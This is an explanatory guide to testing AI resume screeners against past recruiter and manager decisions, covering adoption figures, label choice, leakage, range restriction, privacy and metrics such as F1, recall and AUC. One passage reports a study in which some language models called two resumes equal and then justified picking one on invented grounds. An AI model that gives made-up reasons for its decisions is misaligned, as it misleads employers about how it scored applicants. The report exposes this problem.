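# Evaluating AI resume screening against real hiring decisions

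## How AI screens job applications, and what a test against past decisions is

An AI resume screener is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applications before the employer interviews anyone. The simplest screeners search for keywords, while the newest use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to compare a resume with a job description. An employer can test a screener by running it on the applications for an earlier vacancy and comparing its choices with the ones its staff made. This test is cheap and easy to understand, but it is hard to say how much it proves, because it treats the staff's decisions as the right answers.

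### The path of an application

An applicant submits a form and a resume through the employer's website or a job board. Both go into an applicant tracking system, the database recruiters use to follow each application from start to finish. During screening, software, a recruiter or both review the applications and set most of them aside. People then choose which of the remaining applicants to interview, and those applicants form the shortlist. After one or more rounds of interviews, the employer makes an offer.

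Employers reject most applicants at the screening step. In *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, Fuller, Raman and colleagues reported that the average corporate vacancy drew about 250 applications by the end of the 2010s, up from almost 120 early in the decade. They also found that companies typically interviewed four to six people. At those numbers, roughly one applicant in fifty gets an interview.

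The best-known employers receive far more applications. According to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internship, McKinsey more than 1 million in the same year and Google over 3 million. A recruiter who spent one minute on each Goldman Sachs application would need about 5,250 hours, or roughly two and a half working years. Unsuitable applicants are also a problem. According to Onrec's *Almost half of employers are upskilling their workers* (2026), the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, surveyed just over 1,000 UK employers for its 2026 report on recruitment, and 58% had seen more unsuitable applicants over the past year.

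### Keyword rules, trained models and language models

The oldest screeners apply rules that a recruiter writes. According to Fuller and colleagues, the recruiter usually starts by entering hard requirements, such as a degree or a licence, and the software removes everyone who lacks them. It then ranks the remaining applicants on preferences, such as years of experience or the presence of certain words. Some rules instead remove anyone who has a given attribute. Among employers that used their recruiting software in this way, 48% filtered out applicants for middle-skills jobs who had employment gaps of more than six months. The screener outputs a pass or a fail, sometimes with a rank.

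Anyone can read a screening rule, but systems apply it literally. They may reject an applicant who describes a skill in different words from the job advertisement, or one who spent seven months caring for a sick parent. Communications of the ACM's *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* reports examples from Joseph Fuller, who led the Harvard research. Systems rejected nurses for having no programming background when the job only required them to use a computer, and rejected shop workers trained in inventory management because they had never cleaned a shop floor.

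A trained model doesn't use written rules. Its developer collects past applications and their outcomes, and fits a statistical model to them. The model then scores a new application higher the more it resembles those that succeeded before. Sorting by score produces a ranking, and a cutoff divides the ranking into passes and fails. Since nobody chooses the criteria, they can be odd. In late 2018, according to Communications of the ACM, a client of a Minneapolis law firm was vetting such a tool and found that its ideal applicant was named Jared and played lacrosse. Playing lacrosse may correlate with teamwork, but it also correlates with gender and race.

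In an earlier and more serious case, Amazon built a tool to rank resumes and abandoned it after finding that it marked down those containing the word "women's". The World Economic Forum article recounts the episode, which became public in 2018. Even if no programmer intends it, a model fitted to past outcomes will penalize a word if resumes containing it fared worse in the records, whatever the reason.

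Language models need no hiring history from the employer. A recruiter supplies the job description, a list of criteria and a resume, all in ordinary prose, and can ask for a grade on each criterion, an overall score, a recommendation on whether to interview, or a choice between two applicants. The model can also give a written reason, but that reason may be false. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave models pairs of equally qualified resumes and found that some models wrote that the two were equal, then justified a choice on invented grounds, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. The written reason is therefore another output to check, not a record of how the model arrived at the score.

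In practice the types mix. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of the research, traces the field from rules and search engines through trained models to language models and, most recently, agents that carry out several recruiting steps in a row. The review stresses that these eras overlap, and that working products keep hard filters and human review while adding newer parts. A language model may therefore see only the applicants who meet an old degree requirement. An evaluator has to establish which part of this chain is being tested and who sets the cutoff, because a score of 71 out of 100 can't lead to a rejection until someone decides how many people to interview.

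### How many employers use them

Survey results vary widely depending on who is asked and about what. SHRM, a large US association of human resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations that used AI somewhere in human resources, and 27% in organisations that used it for recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM (2026) noted in a recap of a March forum that resume screening is one of the common uses, but recruiting also includes tasks such as writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews, so 27% is an upper limit on AI screening within the sample. The figures are a rough guide to employers in general, because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722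 in another.

Hiring managers report a much higher figure. In a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells resume-writing tools, nearly 80% of them said they used AI in hiring, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. That figure presumably includes managers who use AI only to organise interviews. Only 19% said AI screened out some candidates under rules that people had set, and 6% let it advance or reject candidates with limited human review. *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment* (Hale, 2026) reported that most firms were still not using it in September 2026. Between a quarter and a half of employers probably use AI in recruiting, with a higher share among the largest, and few appear to leave rejections to it alone.

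This is hard to reconcile with the claim, repeated in many articles and papers, that 90% of employers screen applicants by machine. The World Economic Forum article states that "more than 90%" of employers use an automated system to filter or rank applications. Castleman and colleagues give the figure as "roughly 90%", qualify it with "allegedly", and cite that article and a *New York Times* report.

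The likely origin is *Hidden Workers*, for which Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Some of their questions were about recruitment management systems, software that helps recruiters advertise jobs, score candidates and schedule interviews. Only 63% of the employers had such a system. *Hidden Workers* reports that more than 90% of employers used their system to do a first filtering or ranking of applicants (94% for middle-skills jobs and 92% for high-skills jobs), but that can only be a share of the 63% who had one. This means a little under 60% of all the employers surveyed used a system this way (0.63 × 0.94 ≈ 0.59).

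The figure describes conventional recruiting software, not AI in the present sense. The executives answered in January and February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, and a rule that drops everyone without a degree is enough to count as filtering.

A second statistic has changed its meaning in a similar way. Fuller and colleagues cite research by the company Jobscan that found 99% of Fortune 500 companies use an applicant tracking system. In Communications of the ACM, this became 99% using "algorithmic screening". These claims differ because a company can use a tracking system to store applications without using it to reject anyone.

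There is no good figure for how widely employers use language models in hiring. Castleman and colleagues hypothesize that many government agencies and smaller companies use general-purpose models for hiring without adapting them, but add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get.

### The test

An employer could, for example, test an AI screener on a vacancy that closed last year, for which 250 people applied and five were interviewed. The employer removes anything that reveals the outcome from the records, gives the screener the same applications and job description that the recruiter had, and asks it to pick five. The employer then compares each of the screener's decisions with the application's label, "interviewed" or "not interviewed". If three of the five picks were interviewed, the screener missed two of the recruiter's choices, picked two people the recruiter rejected,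 and agreed with the recruiter on the other 243 rejections. Because nearly all the applications are rejected, evaluators tend to prefer measures such as F1, which don't count agreed rejections.

A test against past decisions appeals to employers because the records already exist, mistakes don't harm live applicants, and the employer can compare two products on the same vacancy before paying for either. Measuring how well new employees do their jobs instead would take a year or more. Suppliers often offer little evidence themselves. Manish Raghavan, who has studied the claims of hiring-software companies, told Communications of the ACM that these companies have no obligation to publish data on the validity of their assessments, meaning how far a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Legal risk is another reason to test, now that applicants have sued Workday, a large supplier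 of hiring software, over alleged discrimination in screening.

Many employers check very little at present. In the SHRM survey, 56% of respondents said their organisations did not formally measure the success of their AI investments. This habit predates AI. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026), the full account of the CIPD survey, found that only 19% of organisations measured the return on their recruitment spending. Even a crude comparison with last year's shortlist is therefore an improvement, because it will expose a screener that picks almost at random or rejects nearly everyone the recruiters valued.

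A test against past decisions cannot show whether the recruiters were right. The classic evidence that recruiters may be wrong is a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered real job advertisements with invented resumes, assigned the names at random, and counted how many employers called back. Callbacks depended on whether the name sounded white or Black. Castleman and colleagues cite the experiment when they object to the usual ways of testing language models for hiring, which measure correlation with human ratings or overlap with people hired in the past. They argue that human decisions are a poor baseline for valid ones.

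The Amazon episode strengthens the objection. Suppose an employer's recruiters had passed over well-qualified women for years. A model that had learned the same pattern would match their shortlists more often than one that had not, so it would score higher on the test.

Old filters cause a related problem. In *Hidden Workers*, 88% of employers with recruitment management systems agreed that their process at least sometimes removed qualified applicants for high-skills jobs because they did not match the exact criteria. For middle-skills jobs, the share was 94%. All those applicants are labelled "not interviewed", although in many cases no recruiter ever opened their application. If a new screener picks one of them, the choice counts as an error in the test. The employer cannot tell from the records alone whether the choice was wrong, because nobody interviewed the applicant or saw them do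 the job.

A screener that matches good decisions on old applications may still do less well in use, because applicants adapt their resumes to the software and recruiters who see a score before reading a resume may read it differently. Zhao and Wei therefore treat a gain on stored records as evidence about the task in those records, not as proof of better hiring or job performance. None of the 40 representative works they coded for their review established that a system could safely make the final employment decision by itself.

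## Choose the records and the decision to predict

Before testing a screener on old applications, an employer must choose which recorded decision to use as the label and which applicants to include in the test. Either choice can change the result as much as switching screeners.

### What each label measures

An applicant tracking system usually records several decisions about each applicant: whether the recruiter shortlisted them, whether the company made them an offer, and whether they accepted it. In some companies, the hiring manager, who will run the new employee's team, also chooses which shortlisted applicants to interview.

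The recruiter's shortlist shows how the recruiter, who is often not a specialist in the job, judged the applications. The recruiter saw much the same documents as the AI screener will see, so this label is closest to the task the employer wants to automate. The manager's interview list also reflects the manager's knowledge of the work and the team. An offer also depends on the applicant's interview performance, which a screener can't learn from a resume, and on the strength of the other finalists. A hire also depends on whether the applicant accepts, so the records list an excellent applicant who took a job elsewhere as "not hired".

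Whoever builds a model has to turn an employer's wish for "good workers" into a specific outcome, as *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out. Some tests merge several outcomes into one. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), for example, used roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, and counted a candidate as successful after an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Merging yields more positive cases, but readers can't tell from the result which of these decisions the screener predicts.

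Fewer applicants have a positive label when the decision to predict comes later in hiring. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) analysed 799,000 applications for 3,608 vacancies at eight US technology companies. A typical vacancy drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the recruiter's screening, 7 got past the first interview and 2 received offers. The base rate, the share of applicants with the positive label, therefore falls from 15% for screening to 3% for the first interview and under 1% for offers.

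The same study trained one model to predict recruiters' screening decisions and another to predict hiring managers' decisions after the first interview. It measured both by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant with the positive label scores above a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The recruiter model reached 0.83 and the manager model 0.68. Managers' decisions are harder to predict from a resume, partly because managers have met the applicant. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged only 0.43. It was 0.49 in finance and accounting jobs and 0.35 in legal and public relations jobs, perhaps because technical skills are easier to read from a resume than social ones.

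### One screener, two results

Suppose 200 people apply for a job. The recruiter shortlists 20, and the manager interviews five of them. A screener also picks 20 people, and 14 of them are on the recruiter's shortlist, compared with an average of two if it had picked at random. But its picks include only two of the five people the manager interviewed. Drawing 14 names at random from the shortlist would have found three or four on average. The screener predicts whom the recruiter will shortlist, but not which of those applicants the manager will interview.

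Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a Fortune 500 company's recruitment of consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. They trained a model to predict whom the recruiters would interview, and it reached an AUC of 0.77. Among the applicants who were interviewed, however, the model's scores had only a very slight negative correlation with being hired. A second model, trained on hiring outcomes, predicted hiring much better. Where the two models favoured different interviewees, the company had hired 5 to 8% of those favoured by the first model and 17 to 20% of those favoured by the second.

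Recruiters and managers also disagree when no model is involved. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two experiments in which hiring managers interviewed shortlisted applicants without knowing how the recruiters had chosen them. In one experiment, managers passed 29% of the applicants whom recruiters had shortlisted without AI interviews, and in the other they passed 34%. A screener that reproduced those shortlists perfectly would have sent managers the same applicants, most of whom they rejected.

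The manager's decision isn't necessarily the better target. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* argues from a mathematical model that a screener should differ from the manager. Each gives a noisy reading of an applicant's quality, and two readings with different errors provide more information than two with the same errors. If two screeners predict true quality equally well, the company should buy the one that agrees less with its managers. The argument is sound, but it is only usable by employers that can measure true quality, and few can.

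The practical choice is to use the decision the screener will take over, normally the recruiter's, as the label, and to report the result against the manager's decision as well. Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) argue in *AutoScreen-FW* that recruiters in the same company often disagree about a resume, so a test should run against several sets of answers in parallel instead of treating one as the truth.

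Xu and colleagues could not get recruiters' judgments, so they used three OpenAI models as stand-ins and had each grade 1,655 Japanese graduate applications as high or low quality. The three disagreed on 39% of them. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then scored 69%, 84% or 74% accuracy, depending on which stand-in's grades were treated as correct. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the weaker GPT-5-nano never lowered accuracy by more than about eight percentage points, so the choice of stand-in mattered more than the choice between these two products. Three models from one company are a poor substitute for three recruiters, and the 39% should not be read as an estimate of how often people disagree. But an employer with two recruiters can easily adapt the procedure by asking both to judge the same sample and reporting the screener's agreement with each.

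### How the pool changes the difficulty

In an open pool, many applicants clearly lack what the job needs, and almost any screener can rank them last. Once someone has removed them, the remaining applicants are much alike, so the same screener scores lower in the evaluation.

A screener's AUC depends partly on how many plainly unqualified applicants are in the pool. Suppose a recruiter shortlisted 10 of 100 applicants, and of the rest, 30 were plausible and 60 plainly unqualified. If the screener always ranks a shortlisted applicant above an unqualified one, but above a plausible one only 65% of the time, its AUC on the whole pool is (60 × 1 + 30 × 0.65) / 90, or 0.88. Without the 60 unqualified applicants, the same screener's AUC is 0.65. Sood's *RecruitBench* is a hard test because it was built from candidates whom recruiters had already selected. The manager model's 0.68 in *Algorithmic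 Hiring and Diversity* also comes from a pool of already selected candidates, so it is not directly comparable with the recruiter model's 0.83.

Psychologists who study hiring tests call this range restriction. It is most severe when the records date from a period in which the employer already used the screener, because everyone left in the pool scored above its cutoff. A standard formula estimates what the correlation between score and outcome would be in the full pool. If r is the correlation among the people who remain, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the full pool divided by the standard deviation among those people, the corrected correlation is ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²). With r = 0.30 and u = 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.43. The formula assumes the same straight-line relation holds across the whole range of scores, which is at best roughly true for a yes-or-no label.

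The correction for range restriction is easy to misuse. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, describe flaws in how earlier reviews of hiring tests applied it, and the revised estimates often differ substantially from the old ones. *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, a reply to critics of that work, supports the correction only where information about the applicant pool exists, and says the restriction is small in many settings. An employer that kept all its applications can avoid most of the problem by comparing the AI's results with the recruiter's shortlist across the full pool, then reporting results for the filtered pool separately.

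Some evaluators make the opposite mistake and add resumes from other vacancies to the pool. Most of these are too easy to reject, and a few are wrongly marked as bad matches. *ConFit v2* (2025), which presents a matching model, examined high-scoring, unlabeled pairs of resumes and jobs and found that many were good matches where the candidate had never applied.

### How the records mislead

A rejection in the records often has little to do with the applicant. In the larger of their two experiments, Aka and colleagues had recruiters shortlist exactly 35 people from each of two groups, one of 8,957 applicants and one of 25,536, because the manager had only that many interview slots. The 36th-best applicant in each group was therefore labeled as rejected, just as the worst was.

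Recruiters also can't read every application when thousands arrive. They may sort by a keyword score and stop when the list is full, leaving late applications unread. If the tracking system logs who opened each application and when, the evaluator should separate the unread ones from those a recruiter read and rejected. The decision can also depend on which recruiter read the application. At the company Li and colleagues studied, applications went to recruiters at random, yet a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th.

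Positive labels can be just as misleading. An employee's referral may get someone an interview regardless of their resume. When a shortlisted person drops out, the employer may invite a replacement from further down the list, who then looks like a first choice in the records. The evaluator should mark referrals and replacements and check whether the result changes without them.

Evaluations need a separate rule for applicants who withdraw. In the smaller experiment by Aka and colleagues, 32 of the 140 shortlisted applicants missed the final interview. Counting them as failures put the pass rate for the resume-only group at 29%, while leaving them out raised it to 38%. Zhao and Wei recommend recording the outcome as unknown, not negative, for applicants who withdrew or whose vacancy closed early. The same applies to offers and hires. Li and colleagues warn against recording everyone who had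 no interview as a poor candidate, because this confuses the recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision.

Leakage, the opposite error, makes a screener look better than it is. It happens when the screener sees information that did not exist when the recruiter decided. A note reading "strong on the phone", an interview date or a revised resume that the applicant sent before the interview all reveal the decision. The safe rule, which Zhao and Wei also give, is to show the screener only what was on file at the time of the decision. Someone should also read a few dozen complete inputs to look for traces of the outcome, because deleting the outcome column is not enough.

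Scores from older screening software cause a related problem. Recruiters in Aka and colleagues' experiments saw a keyword-based score for every applicant. In the smaller experiment, the applicants they shortlisted from resumes alone had an average score of 92 out of 100. If a new screener works like the old software, its agreement with such a shortlist partly measures how closely the recruiters followed the old scores.

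### Setting up the test

The employer should write down the label, the exclusions and the cutoff before anyone sees a result. Otherwise it is too easy to try several combinations and keep the one with the most flattering result. A simple cutoff is to have the model select as many people for each vacancy as the recruiters chose. Li and colleagues used a similar rule, letting their models pick as many people each month as the recruiters had interviewed that month.

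Next, the evaluator replaces each applicant's name with a random code and removes contact details and other identifiers. Gender, ethnicity and similar data go into a separate file under the same code, so that the employer can compare results across groups without showing the screener these data. For example, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* removed names, locations and phone numbers from the resumes but kept self-reported gender and race for the bias analysis.

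The evaluator then divides the hiring rounds into some for tuning and others for the test. Tuning includes rewriting the prompt after looking at the screener's mistakes. The separation matters because the best result from many attempts is usually partly luck. For each small open model they tested, Xu and colleagues tried every combination of several settings, such as how many example resumes to include, and reported the best accuracy from dozens of attempts. One of these models beat GPT-5-mini by about two points against one of the three judges, but they did not run the same search for GPT-5-mini, so some of that lead is probably luck.

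Splitting the records by date is closest to real use, since employers apply a screener to future applicants. Li and colleagues built their models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on those from 2018 and 2019. Splitting the applicants within each vacancy at random, as Sood did, only tests how well the screener handles new applicants for jobs already in the training data. To test it on new jobs, an employer has to keep whole vacancies out of the training data.

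Evaluators should report results for each job as well as overall, because a pooled figure can be very misleading. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants got interviews for one job and 10 of 100 for another. A useless screener gives every applicant for the first job 60 points and every applicant for the second 40. Its AUC is 0.5 within each job but 0.74 across all 200 applicants, because it gives higher scores for the job with the higher interview rate. Gaps of this size are realistic, since interview rates in *RecruitBench* ranged from 11.8% to 52.7%.

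Finally, the test needs enough positive cases. If a vacancy had five interviewees and the screener found three, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would find in the long run is about 23% to 88%. If it found 60 out of 100, the interval is 50% to 69%. At five interviews per vacancy, collecting 100 positive cases takes 20 vacancies and perhaps 5,000 applications. Smaller employers will have to combine several hiring rounds for the same or very similar jobs, and even then they can only detect large differences between screeners.

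### Reusing old applications

People sent in these resumes to get a particular job, so the employer should check whether its privacy notice covered using them to test software, and whether it should still have the files at all. If it asks for consent now, many former applicants will not reply, and those who do may not be typical. In Europe consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful when the person still hopes for a job. In *Recruitment rewired*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, commits to holding employers to account for applicants' information rights. Zhao and Wei note that the ICO's earlier audit of recruitment AI suppliers found data being kept indefinitely and software that guessed people's gender or ethnicity.

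A list of employers and dates is often enough to identify someone, even after the name is removed from a resume. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend open models that a company can run on its own computers, so that no resume goes to an outside supplier. The file with group data needs the most protection. An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 allows the use of such sensitive data to detect bias, but only under narrow conditions. Zhao and Wei advise restricting access, logging every use and setting a deletion date.

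If an employer deletes rejected applicants' files after six months but keeps those of the people it hired, it can't run the test on last year's records because they include only the hires. The employer would have to plan the test and tell applicants about it while the vacancy is still open.

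## Score the match: precision, recall and F1

Once the records are ready, the employer runs the screener on them and counts how often its choices match the label. In an invented example, 200 people apply for a vacancy and the recruiter interviews 20 of them. The screener advances 30 applicants, including 12 of the 20 interviewees. Each applicant falls into one of four cells.

| | Interviewed | Not interviewed | Total |
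|---|---|---|---|
| Screener advances | 12 (true positives, TP) | 18 (false positives, FP) | 30 |
| Screener rejects | 8 (false negatives, FN) | 162 (true negatives, TN) | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

"True" and "false" mean only that the screener agreed or disagreed with the recruiter.

Precision is the share of advanced applicants whom the recruiter also interviewed, TP / (TP + FP), which is 12/30 or 0.40. Recall is the share of interviewees whom the screener advances, TP / (TP + FN), which is 12/20 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), or 24/50 = 0.48. A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of two numbers, so perfect recall can't make up for very poor precision.

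Screeners with different precision and recall can have the same F1. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) give an example in which precision of 0.94 with recall of 0.65 and precision of 0.65 with recall of 0.93 both produce an F1 of 0.77. They advise always reporting precision and recall next to F1. They also suggest F*, defined as TP / (TP + FP + FN), for readers who want one number with a plain meaning. Here F* is 12/38, or 0.32, because the recruiter and the screener chose 38 people between them and agreed on 12. F* always ranks screeners in the same order as F1.

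Accuracy, the share of all decisions on which the screener and the recruiter agree, is 174/200, or 87%. This is much higher than the F1 of 0.48, but a screener that rejected all 200 applicants would have an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of zero.

### The score for advancing everyone

One weakness of F1 is that a screener can score above zero by advancing everyone. Its recall is then 1 and its precision equals the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). With 20 interviewees among 200 applicants, p is 0.10 and F1 is 0.18. A useful screener has to score higher than this, and 0.48 is well above it.

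Picking 30 applicants at random would do worse, with an expected F1 of 0.12. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a system with no information about the cases gets its highest expected F1 by accepting all of them. If the recruiter interviewed *a* people, a fraction *p* of all applicants, a screener that picks *c* applicants at random can expect *pc* true positives. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, always equals *a* + *c*. Expected F1 is therefore 2*pc* / (*a* + *c*), which keeps rising as *c* grows. Setting a poor screener's cutoff to maximise F1 will therefore tend to let nearly everybody through.

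The F1 score for advancing everyone also rises with the base rate, from 0.04 when the employer interviews 2% of applicants to 0.46 at 30% and 0.67 at 50%. In Sood's test, where about 31% of candidates reached an interview, accepting everyone gave an F1 of 0.475, slightly higher than that of a keyword ruleset.

A useful screener's F1 also depends on the base rate. The screener in the example advances 60% of interviewees and 10% of everyone else. At the same rates, in a larger round with 20 interviewees among 1,000 applicants, it would advance 98 people whom the recruiter rejected, and its F1 would drop to 0.18. With 100 interviewees among 200 applicants, its F1 would be 0.71.

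Even the ranking of two screeners can change with the base rate, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out. A more lenient screener might advance 90% of interviewees and 30% of the rest. In the original round it advances 72 people, 18 of them interviewees, for an F1 of 0.39 against the first screener's 0.48. Where the recruiter interviewed half the applicants, the lenient screener scores higher, 0.82 to 0.71. A supplier's F1 therefore means little without the base rate, and an employer should compare F1 values only when they come from the same applications.

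### Picking as many people as the recruiter did

If the screener must pick exactly as many applicants as the recruiter interviewed, every wrong pick takes an interviewee's place. False positives then equal false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. For example, if the screener's 20 highest-scoring applicants include 10 of the 20 interviewees, all three measures are 0.50, meaning the screener reproduced half the shortlist. Picking 20 applicants at random would reproduce a tenth of it on average.

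Christen and colleagues give another reason for this rule. F1 can be rewritten as an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision, where the weight on recall is the number interviewed divided by the sum of the number interviewed and the number advanced. Recall gets a weight of 20/50, or 0.40, for the screener that advances 30 people, and 20/92, or 0.22, for the lenient one that advances 72. Comparing their F1 values therefore means judging each by a different standard. The two screeners have the same weights only if they advance the same number of people, and recall and precision count equally only if that number is 20.

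### What F1 assumes about costs

If another 1,000 plainly unqualified people had applied and the screener had rejected them all, accuracy would have risen from 87% to 98%, while F1 would have stayed at 0.48 because it ignores correct rejections. Christen and colleagues trace F1 to a 1979 book on information retrieval by the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen. A search engine's score shouldn't rise just because it leaves out millions of irrelevant documents. Hiring is similar because most rejections are easy, but Christen and colleagues warn against using F1 where the treatment of negative cases matters.

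A more serious problem for employers is that F1 counts a false positive and a false negative equally. If a recruiter reads every application that the screener advances, a false positive wastes a few minutes, but a false negative means the employer misses someone it wanted to meet, because nobody reads the application again. For this reason, Sood treats wrong rejections as the worse error and uses recall as the second measure after AUC. Precision matters more if the screener sends people straight to an interview, because each false positive then takes up a manager's time.

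The first screener misses 8 interviewees and causes 18 wasted readings, while the lenient one misses 2 and causes 54. The lenient screener saves six interviewees but adds 36 wasted readings, so it is the better choice if missing one interviewee is worse than six wasted readings. At three minutes each, six readings take 18 minutes of a recruiter's time. Few employers would consider a promising applicant worth less than that, yet the first screener has the higher F1.

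*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) shows the same effect with 2,000 simulated cases, a tenth of them positive. The paper assumes that a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm and compares five ways of setting the cutoff. The cutoff with the highest F1 found 78% of the positive cases and had the highest cost of the five. The cutoff with the lowest cost found 95%, with a precision of only 0.35, and cost 42% less than the F1 cutoff.

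F1 implies a trade-off between the two errors, but that trade-off shifts with the quality of the screener, even when the employer's costs stay the same. Lipton and colleagues proved that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. If a screener's best possible F1 is 0.48, the cutoff is a 24% chance of being an interviewee, which means accepting about three wasted readings to find one more interviewee. If its best possible F1 is 0.80, the cutoff is 40%, which means accepting only one and a half wasted readings.

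### F-beta, fixed workloads and AUC

F-beta lets the employer choose the trade-off between precision and recall. Its formula is (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP), and β = 1 gives F1. With β = 2 (F2), a false negative adds four times as much to the denominator as a false positive. The first screener's F2 is 60 / (60 + 32 + 18), or 0.55, which is now lower than the lenient screener's.

| | Advanced | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | Accuracy |
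|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screener | 30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 87% |
| Lenient screener | 72 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 72% |
| Advance everyone | 200 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 10% |
| Reject everyone | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, compared more than 20 measures and found that F-beta was one of the few that account for how serious different errors are. It suits an employer who needs a single figure and can say beforehand how much worse a miss is than a false positive. But beta is hard to choose, because few people can say whether it should be 2 or 3.

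A limit on reading time is easier to state. If the recruiters can read 30 applications, the employer takes each screener's 30 highest-scoring applicants and compares recall. The first screener has a recall of 0.60, against 0.15 for a random pick. Since the workload and the number of interviewees are both fixed, precision and F1 would rank the screeners in the same order. The employer can also require a recall of 90% and count how many applications someone would have to read to reach it. For most employers that keep a recruiter in the process, recall at a fixed workload should be the main result.

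AUC is useful when nobody has decided on a cutoff. In the example, the 20 interviewees and the 180 other applicants form 3,600 pairs. If the interviewee scores higher in 3,060 of them and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.85. A tie would count as half a pair.

If the screener gives only a yes or a no, many pairs tie, and the AUC becomes the average of recall and the share of other applicants the screener rejects. This average, called balanced accuracy, is (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75 here. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this measure over F1 for evaluating language models that act as judges, because the measure does not depend on the base rate.

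AUC has the same advantage, provided the score distributions for interviewees and for other applicants don't change. In one of Baygin and colleagues' simulations, it stayed at 0.866 when the base rate fell from 50% to 1%. Its drawback is that it depends on the whole ranking. If there are 30 places, moving an applicant from 120th to 180th doesn't affect who gets one, but it can change AUC.

Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues that AUC is the most dependable measure across base rates. Christen and colleagues argue that it should never be used to compare classifiers, because it effectively averages over cutoffs with weights that differ between classifiers. An employer that knows its workload can avoid most of the dispute by choosing the screener on recall and reporting AUC as extra information.

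### How much of the result is chance

For the confidence interval around a proportion such as recall, Baygin and colleagues recommend the Wilson formula. If k of n cases are successes, p̂ is k/n and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For recall, 12 out of 20, the interval is 0.39 to 0.78, so the screener might find anywhere from about two in five to nearly four in five of the people this employer would interview. For precision, 12 out of 30, the interval is 0.25 to 0.58.

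The usual way to calculate an interval for F1 is the bootstrap, because F1 isn't a simple proportion. A computer draws 200 applicants at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates F1. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A shortcut is to calculate the Wilson interval for F*, which is a proportion, and convert both ends to F1. For 12 out of 38, the Wilson interval is 0.19 to 0.47, which gives an F1 interval of about 0.32 to 0.64. When the data cover many vacancies, the bootstrap should draw whole vacancies, because one recruiter's decisions for one job are not independent of each other.

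Two screeners tested on the same applicants need a paired comparison. Suppose a rival product also advances 30 people and finds the same 12 interviewees plus three more, for a recall of 0.75 against 0.60. McNemar's test, the standard method, uses only the interviewees that one product found and the other missed. Here there are three, all found by the rival. If the products were equally good, all three would favour the same product a quarter of the time, so the employer has little reason yet to prefer the rival.

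### Two recruiters as the reference point

Whether 0.48 is a good score depends on how closely a second recruiter would have matched the first. The employer can find out by giving the same 200 applications to another recruiter and asking for 20 names. If 11 of them are on the original shortlist, the F1 between the two recruiters is 0.55. F1 is the same whichever list serves as the label, because swapping them only exchanges false positives and false negatives. The screener's top 20 included 10 interviewees, just one fewer than the second recruiter's list in this example, for an F1 of 0.50. If the two recruiters had shared 18 names, the same 0.50 would be a poor result.

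Raw agreement is a bad way to make this comparison. Two recruiters who each picked 20 of the 200 at random would agree on 82% of applicants, nearly all of them rejections. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is calculated from how often each side says yes. For the screener that advances 30, observed agreement is 0.87 and chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78, so kappa is 0.09/0.22, or 0.41. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a screener that advances everyone or rejects everyone scores 0. In the test with 20 picks each, kappa is 0.50 between the recruiters and 0.44 between the screener and the first recruiter.

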